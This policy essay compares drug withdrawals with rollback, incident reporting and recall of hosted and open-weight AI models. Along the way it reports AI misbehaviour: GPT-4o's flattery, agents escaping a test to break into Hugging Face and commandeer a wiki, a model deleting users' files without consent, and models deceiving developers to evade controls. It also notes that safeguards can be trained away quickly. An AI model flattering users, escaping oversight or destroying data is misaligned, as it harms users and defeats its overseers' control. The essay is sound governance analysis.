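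If a drug is approved after smaller trials, it has to be withdrawn faster if it proves harmful. The greatest plausible harm before withdrawal is N × (3/n) × T, so if the number of trial patients (n) falls, the time to withdrawal (T) must fall by the same proportion to keep the harm constant. A regulator that accepts 300 trial patients instead of 1,500 would need to detect a problem and end sales within about 14 months instead of six years. The FDA may manage that when a company cooperates, as Ipsen did over tazemetostat, but withdrawing Makena took two and a half years even after the FDA had proposed it.

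## Rollback and incident reporting for AI models run on company servers

Ending sales of a drug can take years, as it did with Makena. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew a faulty version of an AI model from all users in about a day.

OpenAI could move that fast because ChatGPT runs on a hosted model, which stays on its provider's servers. Users send it messages over the internet and never hold a copy, so the provider can replace a faulty version with an earlier one for everybody at once. Engineers call this a rollback. Recall should work at least as well for hosted models as for any other kind of AI.

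### The flattering update of April 2025

The model was GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default at the time. To train such a model, OpenAI gives it prompts, scores its answers and adjusts it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores come from several reward signals, which measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful.

For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving fresher data and the model's memory of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked useful by itself. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement.

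Besides complimenting users, the updated model reinforced their doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users reported that it also supported delusions, according to VentureBeat (2025).

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The update did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and measured their responses. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' ratings over the testers' impressions. The release process included no test for sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement.

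OpenAI's A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery, so a larger test would not have helped. ChatGPT has so many users that even a small test can include more people than any drug trial, which means the rule of three was not the obstacle. Fenfluramine had a similar measurement problem, because doctors prescribed it for more than 20 years before anyone looked closely at its users' heart valves.

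| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded from early use and feedback that the model was misbehaving, and late that night changed its standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | Began the full rollback |
| Tuesday 29 April | Completed the rollback for free users, then for paying users |

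The Decoder (2025) gives the order of the last step. Sunday night's change was like a new warning on a drug label, except that it took effect in every conversation and did not depend on busy doctors reading it.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the flattery clearly went against the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI had therefore identified the fault in advance but had not checked for it before release.

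Afterwards OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to offer some users an early trial version and to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. These changes were sensible, but OpenAI chose them itself and also judged whether it had kept its promises.

### Four days and 500 million users

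About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If all of them had the update for the four days from Friday to Tuesday, their total exposure was

500 million × 4/365 ≈ 5.5 million person-years

Americans took rofecoxib for about 7.3 million person-years during its five years on the market. Comparing this with GPT-4o's four days exaggerates the exposure to GPT-4o, because many people opened ChatGPT only once or twice in that time, and reading a flattering answer is not equivalent to taking a daily tablet. But the comparison shows why a fast rollback does not guarantee that few people come to harm. In the earlier formula, harm = N × r × T + L, a hosted model can have a very large N even when T is very short.

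Nobody knows how many people the update harmed. If one user in 100,000 made a serious mistake because of it, that would be 5,000 people. If OpenAI had given the update to only 1% of users for those four days, the number would have been 50, and five million people could still have noticed the flattery. Leaving more time between volunteers' doses in the TGN1412 trial would have limited harm in the same way.

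The time T includes noticing the harm, deciding what to do and removing the product. Hosting a model on company servers mainly shortens the removal, which was seldom the slowest part with drugs. Troglitazone, for example, stayed on the US market because the FDA decided to keep it there, not because pharmacies were slow to remove it.

OpenAI noticed the flattery within days because users could recognise it. Users would have much more trouble noticing slightly worse medical advice. Suppose an update raised the share of answers that missed a serious illness from 1% to 1.5%. Individual users would have no reason to blame the update, just as doctors had no reason to blame rofecoxib for one patient's heart attack.

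The decision was also unusually easy because everyone could go back to the previous version, whereas some patients lost a treatment that worked when alosetron left the market. A provider can therefore reasonably roll back a model on weaker evidence than a regulator would need to withdraw a drug. Users can still lose something they value, and when OpenAI later retired GPT-4o altogether, users campaigned to get it back.

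A rollback also helps only if the earlier version is better. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, so the version they restored may have had a milder form of the same fault.

### What a rollback leaves in place

A rollback stops supply and ends exposure at almost the same time, which no drug withdrawal can do, but it does not reverse harm the model has already caused. A user who resigned from a job on the model's advice is still unemployed, a company that shipped faulty code from the model still has to find and fix it, and a stranger who received confidential data still has it.

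The problem grows when models take actions as well as produce text. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records cases in which a model deleted users' files and whole business databases without their consent. Restoring an older model would not recover the lost data, though a backup might. OpenAI warns developers who use its monitoring service that blocking a suspicious request does not confirm that the task has stopped or that its earlier steps have been undone, so developers have to check their own records.

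Other companies can also train new models on a hosted model's answers, a technique called distillation. In *You can't recall AI like a defective drug* (Fast Company, 2026), the management writer Faisal Hoque cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese AI companies had used 24,000 accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude, for distillation. If Claude had a hidden fault at the time, models trained on those exchanges may have picked it up, and rolling back Claude would not remove it from them.

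### Who must report an AI incident

Drug companies have long had to report serious reactions. The duties for AI are newer and cover fewer companies.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Without undue delay | In force; the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August |
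| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Most rules for these systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Set by the Act | Takes effect in 2027 |

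Article 55 of the EU AI Act is the important one for a service like ChatGPT. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it requires the provider to track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office. Article 72 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also call for companies to monitor their products after release.

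In 2026, the EU postponed the part of the Act that regulates high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in a different part, but it will probably have little effect until the EU's rules on which systems are high-risk apply. The same reform gave the AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That should prevent some of the confusion that would arise if 27 countries each examined the same chatbot.

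Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found no other jurisdiction with even voluntary AI-specific incident reporting as of May 2026. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, had also counted China, but on either count most of the world has no such rules.

Article 55 requires only the provider to report, not the businesses that use its model. Medicine also gets reports from doctors, who see patients and have no product to defend. A hospital or bank that notices a chatbot giving dangerous advice can complain to the provider, but the provider decides whether the case is serious enough to report to the AI Office.

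### What counts as serious

A doctor can report a drug on suspicion alone, but most AI laws set a much higher threshold for reporting incidents. Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident must have led to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

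California's list is different. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out its four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and people are injured or die
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and people are injured or die
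- outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The last item is the most useful for early warning, because the developer must report the deception even if it has not yet harmed anyone. New York adopted California's definition after an earlier version of its law had set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

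None of these definitions would clearly have covered the GPT-4o update unless someone could connect its advice to a death or serious injury. Incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, exposed the same gap. In July, agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, and OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. But it did not formally report that agents had targeted RubyGems, a software library, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that independent researchers revealed the May incident. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for security flaws to exploit.

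In another incident, agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported it. Hennis (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that it had, citing a Commission spokesman. Euractiv wrote ten days later that it had not. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes the spokesman only as saying that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. That report may have been the one about Hugging Face.

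Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such incidents.

The high reporting threshold matters because drug regulators find many harms by comparing similar cases. If AI companies report only disasters, regulators will not see the minor failures that come before them. Sidhu and colleagues note that industries with long experience of serious accidents routinely record near misses, but AI has no widely used system for doing so.

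The EU's code of practice goes a little further than the law. Hennis points out that companies that sign it must consider near misses when they reassess their risks, though they don't have to report them. The code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced its own reporting scheme in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. These reports are useful, but a company that chooses which failures to publish has a reason to leave out the embarrassing ones. A legal duty to share short, standard reports of near misses with the AI Office would be more reliable. The office would need staff and software to sort through them, as drug regulators do.

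### Counting harms and users

Public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on news stories. The AI Incident Database held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, compared with VigiBase's 42.4 million side-effect reports. The OECD also runs an AI incident database. Mengesha and colleagues warn that such databases over-represent dramatic events reported in English and miss slow or widely scattered harms.

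Even counting the harms in these databases is difficult. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm among American users, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. Some of the 2025 entries covered many people, so the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Neither increase is enough to tell whether chatbots became more dangerous, because the database does not record how many such conversations took place.

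Self-driving cars are an exception. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions and also collects the miles driven, so analysts can calculate collisions per mile. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these official figures with the AI Incident Database, which had only 75 incidents involving such cars over more than ten years. Reports appeared an average of 170 days after the event. The researchers concluded that statistical models could not determine the risk from such data alone, and they recommend that expert panels interpret it.

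Unlike drug regulators, the provider of a hosted model has a nearly complete record of its use. The provider knows how many people used each version and can search their conversations for a particular kind of answer. Where users' settings allow it, OpenAI already uses AI models to examine past conversations in which the user's mood worsened and look for model misbehaviour that might explain the change. This resembles the FDA's active surveillance of health records.

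The provider usually cannot see what happens after a conversation ends. OpenAI knows what its model told a user, but not whether the user then stopped taking a heart medicine. Automatic checks also miss faults inside the service. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### Finding the cause and following up

It is easier to test whether an update changed a model's answers than whether a drug caused a patient's side effect. A provider can give the old and new versions of the model the same prompts thousands of times and compare the answers. This resembles giving a patient a suspect drug again, but without the risk to the patient.

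It is much harder to show that an answer led to an injury, because people also leave jobs, stop taking medicines and harm themselves without a chatbot's encouragement. Researchers would have to compare users of the faulty version with similar people who did not have it. An A/B test could provide these groups if the provider assigned users at random, but someone would still have to find out, with the users' consent, what happened to them afterwards.

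The Commission's reporting form starts with simple questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves firm conclusions to a later report. Article 73 will work the same way for high-risk systems. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), a provider can submit an incomplete first report once a causal link is reasonably likely, and must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Drug companies also report before they know the cause, so the approach is sensible.

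Mengesha and colleagues found that no European authority has to combine or publish AI incident reports, and that the California and New York laws do not require publication either. People outside government cannot check regulators' conclusions against these reports, as independent researchers can with the FDA's published side-effect reports.

### Europe's power to order a recall

OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o voluntarily, as most American drug companies do when they withdraw a product. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to act against a provider that refuses to do so. It can evaluate a general-purpose model, require the provider to reduce a risk, and fine the provider up to 3% of its yearly sales. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission can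 "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

A provider could probably carry out such an order for a hosted model within about a day, but deciding to issue it takes longer. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and Anthropic also said that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. By early December it was still assessing their replies and preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). That is quick by the standards of drug regulation, but slow compared with the spread of GPT-4o's flattery, which reached hundreds of millions of people within days.

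The power also has gaps. An order covers only the EU market, so a provider could block European users and keep the model running elsewhere. The agents that broke into other organisations were still in testing, so a ban on selling them would have made no difference. The Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes uncertainty over whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

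### An FDA for AI

According to Hoque, Senator Richard Blumenthal has proposed the American system of drug regulation as a template for overseeing AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry, examined the FDA's history in 2024 and highlighted the agency's power to keep a product off the market until the company supplies evidence. That power matters for hosted models too, since a rollback cannot restore files the model deleted or undo bad advice it gave.

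Hoque objects that AI differs from medicine in three ways. Bringing a drug to market costs an average of $1.1 billion, so regulators have a limited number of companies to watch, whereas almost anyone can build or adapt a capable AI model. Drugs are physical goods that need factories and transport, while people can copy software at almost no cost. Companies also improve AI models so quickly that a product would be out of date before a drug-style review finished.

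The point about cost is weak for the leading hosted models, because California's law applies to only a handful of developers and regulators know who they are. Hoque's objection is much stronger for smaller companies, which can also run AI services, often by adapting models whose weights someone else has published.

Withdrawing a hosted model can be easier than recovering a drug that has already been distributed, although Hoque writes that nobody can recall software in the way a company recalls a contaminated drug. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o for every user faster than any drug company could empty pharmacies and bathroom cupboards. A hosted model escapes its provider's control only if someone steals the weights or trains another model on its answers. The second has happened to Claude, though a model copied this way may not have all the original's abilities or faults.

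Frequent model updates are a serious problem for any FDA-style system. Anthropic released two major versions of Claude within ten weeks, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, while a phase 3 drug trial takes one to four years. An incident report about a chatbot may also concern a version that no longer exists. A tablet keeps the same ingredients for decades, so an old report of liver failure still applies to the drug patients take today.

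But testing AI can also be much faster than testing drugs. A company can run a million test conversations overnight and find common faults in a few days of limited use. Regulators could require companies to release each new version to a small share of users first, keep the previous version ready to restore, and list in advance the measurements that would trigger a rollback. OpenAI had most of these safeguards in April 2025, but it did not measure flattery.

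## AI models whose weights have been published

In August 2025, about three months after rolling back GPT-4o, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, so anyone could download the model and run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two releases. OpenAI replaced the faulty GPT-4o for everyone within days, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing copies of gpt-oss-120b. Users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face were downloading the model more than three million times a month. Hoque's objection that nobody can recall software is therefore right about gpt-oss-120b, though it is weak against hosted models.

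### What a developer gives up

Unlike users of a hosted model, who depend on the provider for every answer, users of an open-weight model need nothing more from the developer once they have downloaded the weights. WizardLM-2, which Microsoft released in 2024, has 141 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 280 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

A developer can delete the files it posted, but other people may already have posted copies elsewhere. *Background*, the introductory chapter of a 2024 report on open weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the example of the French company Mistral, which published a model through BitTorrent. BitTorrent users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single company can take the file down.

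The developer also cannot impose a correction on every user the way OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It can publish a better version, but each user decides whether to switch, and a criminal who prefers the old version will keep it.

The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. It may know how often people have downloaded the files, but one download can serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers. Drug regulators who rely on spontaneous reports have a similar problem, because the reports don't show how many people took the drug.

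Many users also change the model. They may train it further on legal documents or on a language it handles poorly, then publish the result for others to change again. *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that even well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards this way without noticing (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). An incident may therefore involve a version that the original developer has never seen.

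| What a withdrawal may achieve | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Stop supply | The provider switches the model off | The developer deletes its own files, but mirrors can continue |
| End exposure | Happens at the same moment | Each person who holds a copy decides |
| Reverse harm | Needs separate repair | Needs separate repair |

The provider of a hosted model can act to end the period T in the earlier formula, harm = N × r × T + L. For an open-weight model, as for the live polio vaccine, T has no fixed end.

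### Three attempts to take a model back

A team at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. Microsoft deleted the model within hours. Android Authority reported that the team apologised and said it had "accidentally missed" a test for toxicity, meaning abusive or offensive output, because it was unfamiliar with the new release process.

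Several people had already downloaded and reposted the model, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. One copy, posted by a user called alpindale as *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, was still on Hugging Face 27 months later, in July 2026, and its page showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. The page lists a licence that permanently allows anyone to copy and share the model, so Microsoft would have had little legal basis for demanding its removal.

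The withdrawal also attracted attention to WizardLM-2, which OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers, kept available. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B* describes a surge of interest from people who presumed the model was toxic. OctoAI had a testing firm put nearly 10,000 prompts to the model, which scored 98.3 out of 100, compared with 89.5 for the model Microsoft had built it from. OctoAI had a commercial reason to welcome that result, and the test covered offensive language, not help with crimes. The release probably still did little harm, but the copies would have been just as permanent if the missing test had revealed something serious.

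In autumn 2025 Google's open-weight model Gemma generated a fabricated sexual assault allegation against Senator Marsha Blackburn, with links to news articles that did not exist, according to TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model*. Around 1 November Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers can try out models, but kept it available for use in developers' own software. Google said it had never intended Gemma for consumers, VentureBeat's *Developers beware* reported.

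Senator Marsha Blackburn replied that developers had already copied the weights into hundreds of applications, so the faulty model "has not been contained". *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), from her office, says more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, though that is probably a count of downloads. She was right that Google could not reach those copies. But the removal closed the easiest route for someone who might have asked the model about a senator and believed the answer.

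Early in October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that someone had advertised for offensive hacking. The removal made very little difference to what an attacker could download. Other altered versions from the same uploader stayed online, including one described as refusing only 7.5% of harmful requests, according to the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

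### The argument that release is irreversible

In its 2024 chapter *Public Safety*, the NTIA concluded that the release of weights "cannot feasibly be reversed". The agency also noted that researchers outside the companies mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify holding back a model may appear only after its release.

Drug regulators approve drugs without knowing all their side effects, but they can act on what they learn later. A developer that publishes a model's weights while knowing equally little about its risks cannot rely on withdrawing them later to limit the damage.

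Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button", and they don't expect licences to make up for that. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes. Özcan and colleagues also point out that the industry has no common standard, so one company may publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

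Casper and colleagues add that publishing a model's weights removes safeguards as well as the ability to recall the model. Providers of hosted models often use separate filters to check requests and answers. A developer can publish these filters along with the weights, but users who run their own copy can leave them out.

### Ordering hosts to remove a model

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that the US government could enforce a ban on a dangerous open-weight model. Most people would have to download the model from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on computers rented from a company such as Amazon, and the government can give orders to both. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) compares such a ban to laws against guns and pirated films, which are useful even though some people break them.

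Large models are much easier to control through data centres than small models that run on a laptop. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026, has roughly three trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fit on a hard drive, but running the model at a useful speed requires many data-centre chips, which few individuals own. The NTIA said in 2024 that large and heavily used models were more likely to depend on commercial data centres.

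How much a removal order achieves also depends on whether the harm is accidental or deliberate. Suppose 100,000 people use a model, and an order to the large hosts reduces that to 5,000. If the model harms people by accident, as Gemma did, about 95% of the harm stops. But if the danger comes from 50 criminals among the original users, most of them may find a remaining copy, because they have the strongest reason to look for one.

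A host must also recognise the model under other names and after other people have changed it. Casper and colleagues note that sites like Hugging Face struggle to find everything that breaks their rules. Researchers have developed methods for inferring from a model's weights which earlier model it came from, and these could make such searches more reliable.

MacCarthy concedes that US law cannot easily reach companies abroad and proposes cooperation with China. The two governments may share an interest in stopping criminals. In October 2026 China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious software, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But the two governments may still disagree about which models to remove.

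### Whether old models stop mattering

People mostly move on to newer models. Gpt-oss had about 300 times as many downloads as the reposted WizardLM-2. Özcan and colleagues found that in July 2025, half of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Fewer people therefore encounter an old model's accidental faults each year, just as many drugs disappeared because doctors switched to better ones.

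Unlike a pill, a published model can gain abilities after its release, so tests at that time show only the least it can do. In 2025, researchers found that further training on about 1,000 worked examples, together with more time to reason, made an existing model much better at hard problems. Casper and colleagues cite this result as a reason to think that the abilities a developer advertises may understate what its model can do.

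Whether these gains matter depends on how quickly defences improve. Software companies fix the flaws that hackers use, so a hacking ability from 2024 should be less dangerous in 2027, at least against organisations that install the fixes. Defences against disease improve much more slowly, so a model that could really help someone produce a dangerous virus might be almost as harmful ten years after its release.

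### The risk added to what people already have

Defenders of open weights argue that a government should consider only marginal risk, meaning the risk that publication adds to that from closed models, search engines and models already public. If a library book contains the same instructions, removing them from a model achieves little. In 2024 the NTIA judged that no existing model gave more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than the internet did, and it called the added risk of hacking uncertain.

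In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute compared open-weight and closed models on 70 narrow tests of hacking skill. The best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that debating limits on Mythos, a powerful closed model from Anthropic, no longer made much sense because attackers would soon get similar abilities elsewhere.

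The gap is larger on some difficult tasks. British and American government testers gave Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, 41 tasks involving flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control (the ability to run any code it chose), while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

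But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which a criminal with an ordinary account cannot do. Suppose a closed model could carry out 50% of the attacks that criminals ask for, but its provider blocks nine requests in ten, so it helps with about 5%. An open model that could carry out only 30% would help with six times as many, because nothing blocks the requests. An open model can therefore be well behind the best closed ones and still add a lot of risk. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the British institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from the growing hacking abilities of open models.

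Comparing each model with those already public can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If ten successive releases each add 5% to the risk, every one looks minor, but together they raise it by 63%. The NTIA noted that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another. Marginal risk is still the right measure of what a single decision can achieve, because a government that blocks the eleventh model cannot take back the first ten. But the government also needs to consider the combined risk of the whole series.

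### What defenders gain

Open models also help people protect themselves. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to respond because a hosted commercial model had refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Analysing an attack involves many of the same questions as planning one, so a provider's filters can easily block both.

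The NTIA listed other benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to an outside company, and academics can study how the model works. Researchers can also keep using old versions, so anyone with a copy of WizardLM-2 can still repeat a 2024 test on it.

Some of these benefits do not require publishing the weights. A provider could give approved security teams a hosted model with fewer restrictions, though that would not help a company that was under attack and had not yet applied for access. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check old software that gets little attention. They do, but the checks only help if somebody repairs the flaws, and an attacker may need just one unrepaired flaw.

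The case is weaker for versions with their safeguards removed. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created a tool for making them, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. That may be true, but a small share of criminal users could still do a lot of damage. Andrew Arditi, an AI researcher, wants researchers to look for ways to customise models while keeping more of their safeguards.

### How much evidence to require before blocking a release

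Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, accepts that release is effectively irreversible and thinks an open-weight model will eventually make mass-casualty harm much easier. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) still wants a government to block a release only if it has clear evidence that publication would make a catastrophe much easier than existing tools do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model had reached that level. In other cases, he would give each party duties that match what it controls. For example, developers would test their models, and companies that build products would decide what a model may do without human approval.

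Buytaert once wanted something like an FDA for software. He has dropped the idea because the FDA approves a drug for particular uses, while people use a general-purpose model for many different things. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because doctors may also prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, as they did with fen-phen.

His second condition is sensible, because a ban that only sends people to a foreign website does little good. The first is harder to defend. If evidence of danger often appears only after release, a government that must prove the danger will often be unable to do so before release, when it could still act. Drug law instead requires the company to show that its product is safe enough.

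A reasonable compromise would be to require less evidence to delay a model's release than to ban it. If a government delays a model for three months and further tests find nothing, users lose three months of its benefits, but if it allows the release and a problem emerges that those tests would have found, nobody can recall the weights. Buytaert worries that strict rules would protect the largest companies from competition, but a government could limit this effect by requiring tests only for the most capable models.

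The US government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to MacCarthy. This is backwards for the purposes of recall, because these are the models that companies cannot withdraw.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can learn a good deal about a model by hosting it before publishing the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. For up to 12 days, it could watch how people used the model and still change its plans. OpenAI took three days to conclude that GPT-4o had become too flattering, so even a short hosted stage can reveal obvious faults.

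It will reveal less about deliberate misuse, because a criminal who knows that the weights will be published can wait and use them in private. Harms that develop over months, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot, would also be hard to detect in 12 days. The NTIA's report says that serious research into a model's effects on society can take weeks, months or years.

Developers can also give the weights to approved researchers first, but this is riskier than hosting the model because any researcher can leak the files. Meta tried this with its LLaMA model in early 2023, and the weights soon appeared online.

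Casper and colleagues also describe ways to give users only part of a model. In a split deployment, the developer keeps some of the weights on its own servers and can stop the model from working by disconnecting it. This preserves a form of recall, but it slows the model, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Encrypting the weights so that a model can run only with the developer's help is practical for models with tens of millions of weights, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 100,000 times as large.

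### Testing the model that other people will make

Without recall, a developer needs more evidence before release. The earlier formula for drug trials, m = n × Y / T, gives an idea of how much more. Suppose a company would accept 10,000 test conversations for a hosted model because it could find and remove a fault within four days. If people kept using a published version for 27 months (about 820 days), the same protection against rare accidental faults would take roughly 205 times as many conversations, or about two million.

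That is affordable, unlike enrolling 205 times as many patients in a drug trial. But the calculation assumes that the tests cover the right faults and that users don't modify the model.

To learn how its model could be misused, a developer has to test what the model can do after someone has tried to make it dangerous. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release. They warn that testing only the unmodified model may encourage companies to add superficial safeguards that make the results look good. The FDA advises makers of gene therapies to assume that an untested product persists. An AI developer could similarly assume that somebody will remove its model's safeguards, and publish the weights only if the result would still be acceptable.

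Most safeguards that developers add late in training do not last. Further harmful training has often undone them within dozens of steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. Developers have reported that their more resistant methods withstand thousands of steps, but when other researchers tested these methods, the best lasted only several hundred. Methods that last longer tend to make the model noticeably worse at ordinary tasks.

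### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also try to stop a model from learning dangerous skills. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the data and practice tasks it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general programming. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these precautions.

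Moonshot's effort to cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills lowered the model's success rate from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, so the new model's other improvements added much more hacking ability than the precautions removed.

Moonshot said it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with its open weights. This is a modest promise, because a model can be less capable than the best closed models and still give strong hacking abilities to people whom those models' providers would have blocked.

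Hacking may be especially hard to leave out of a model, because the skills used to find and fix errors in programs are much of what an attacker needs. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an unsolved problem. Filtering training data has worked better in biology, where several teams greatly reduced their models' knowledge of dangerous organisms. One method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. However, OpenAI researchers found that a filter they applied to gpt-oss made little difference.

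Where filtering the training data works, its effects last longer than those of safeguards added after training. Some models trained on filtered data have resisted thousands of steps of harmful training, but a few thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The user must also find suitable training material, and researchers do not yet know how much of an obstacle that is.

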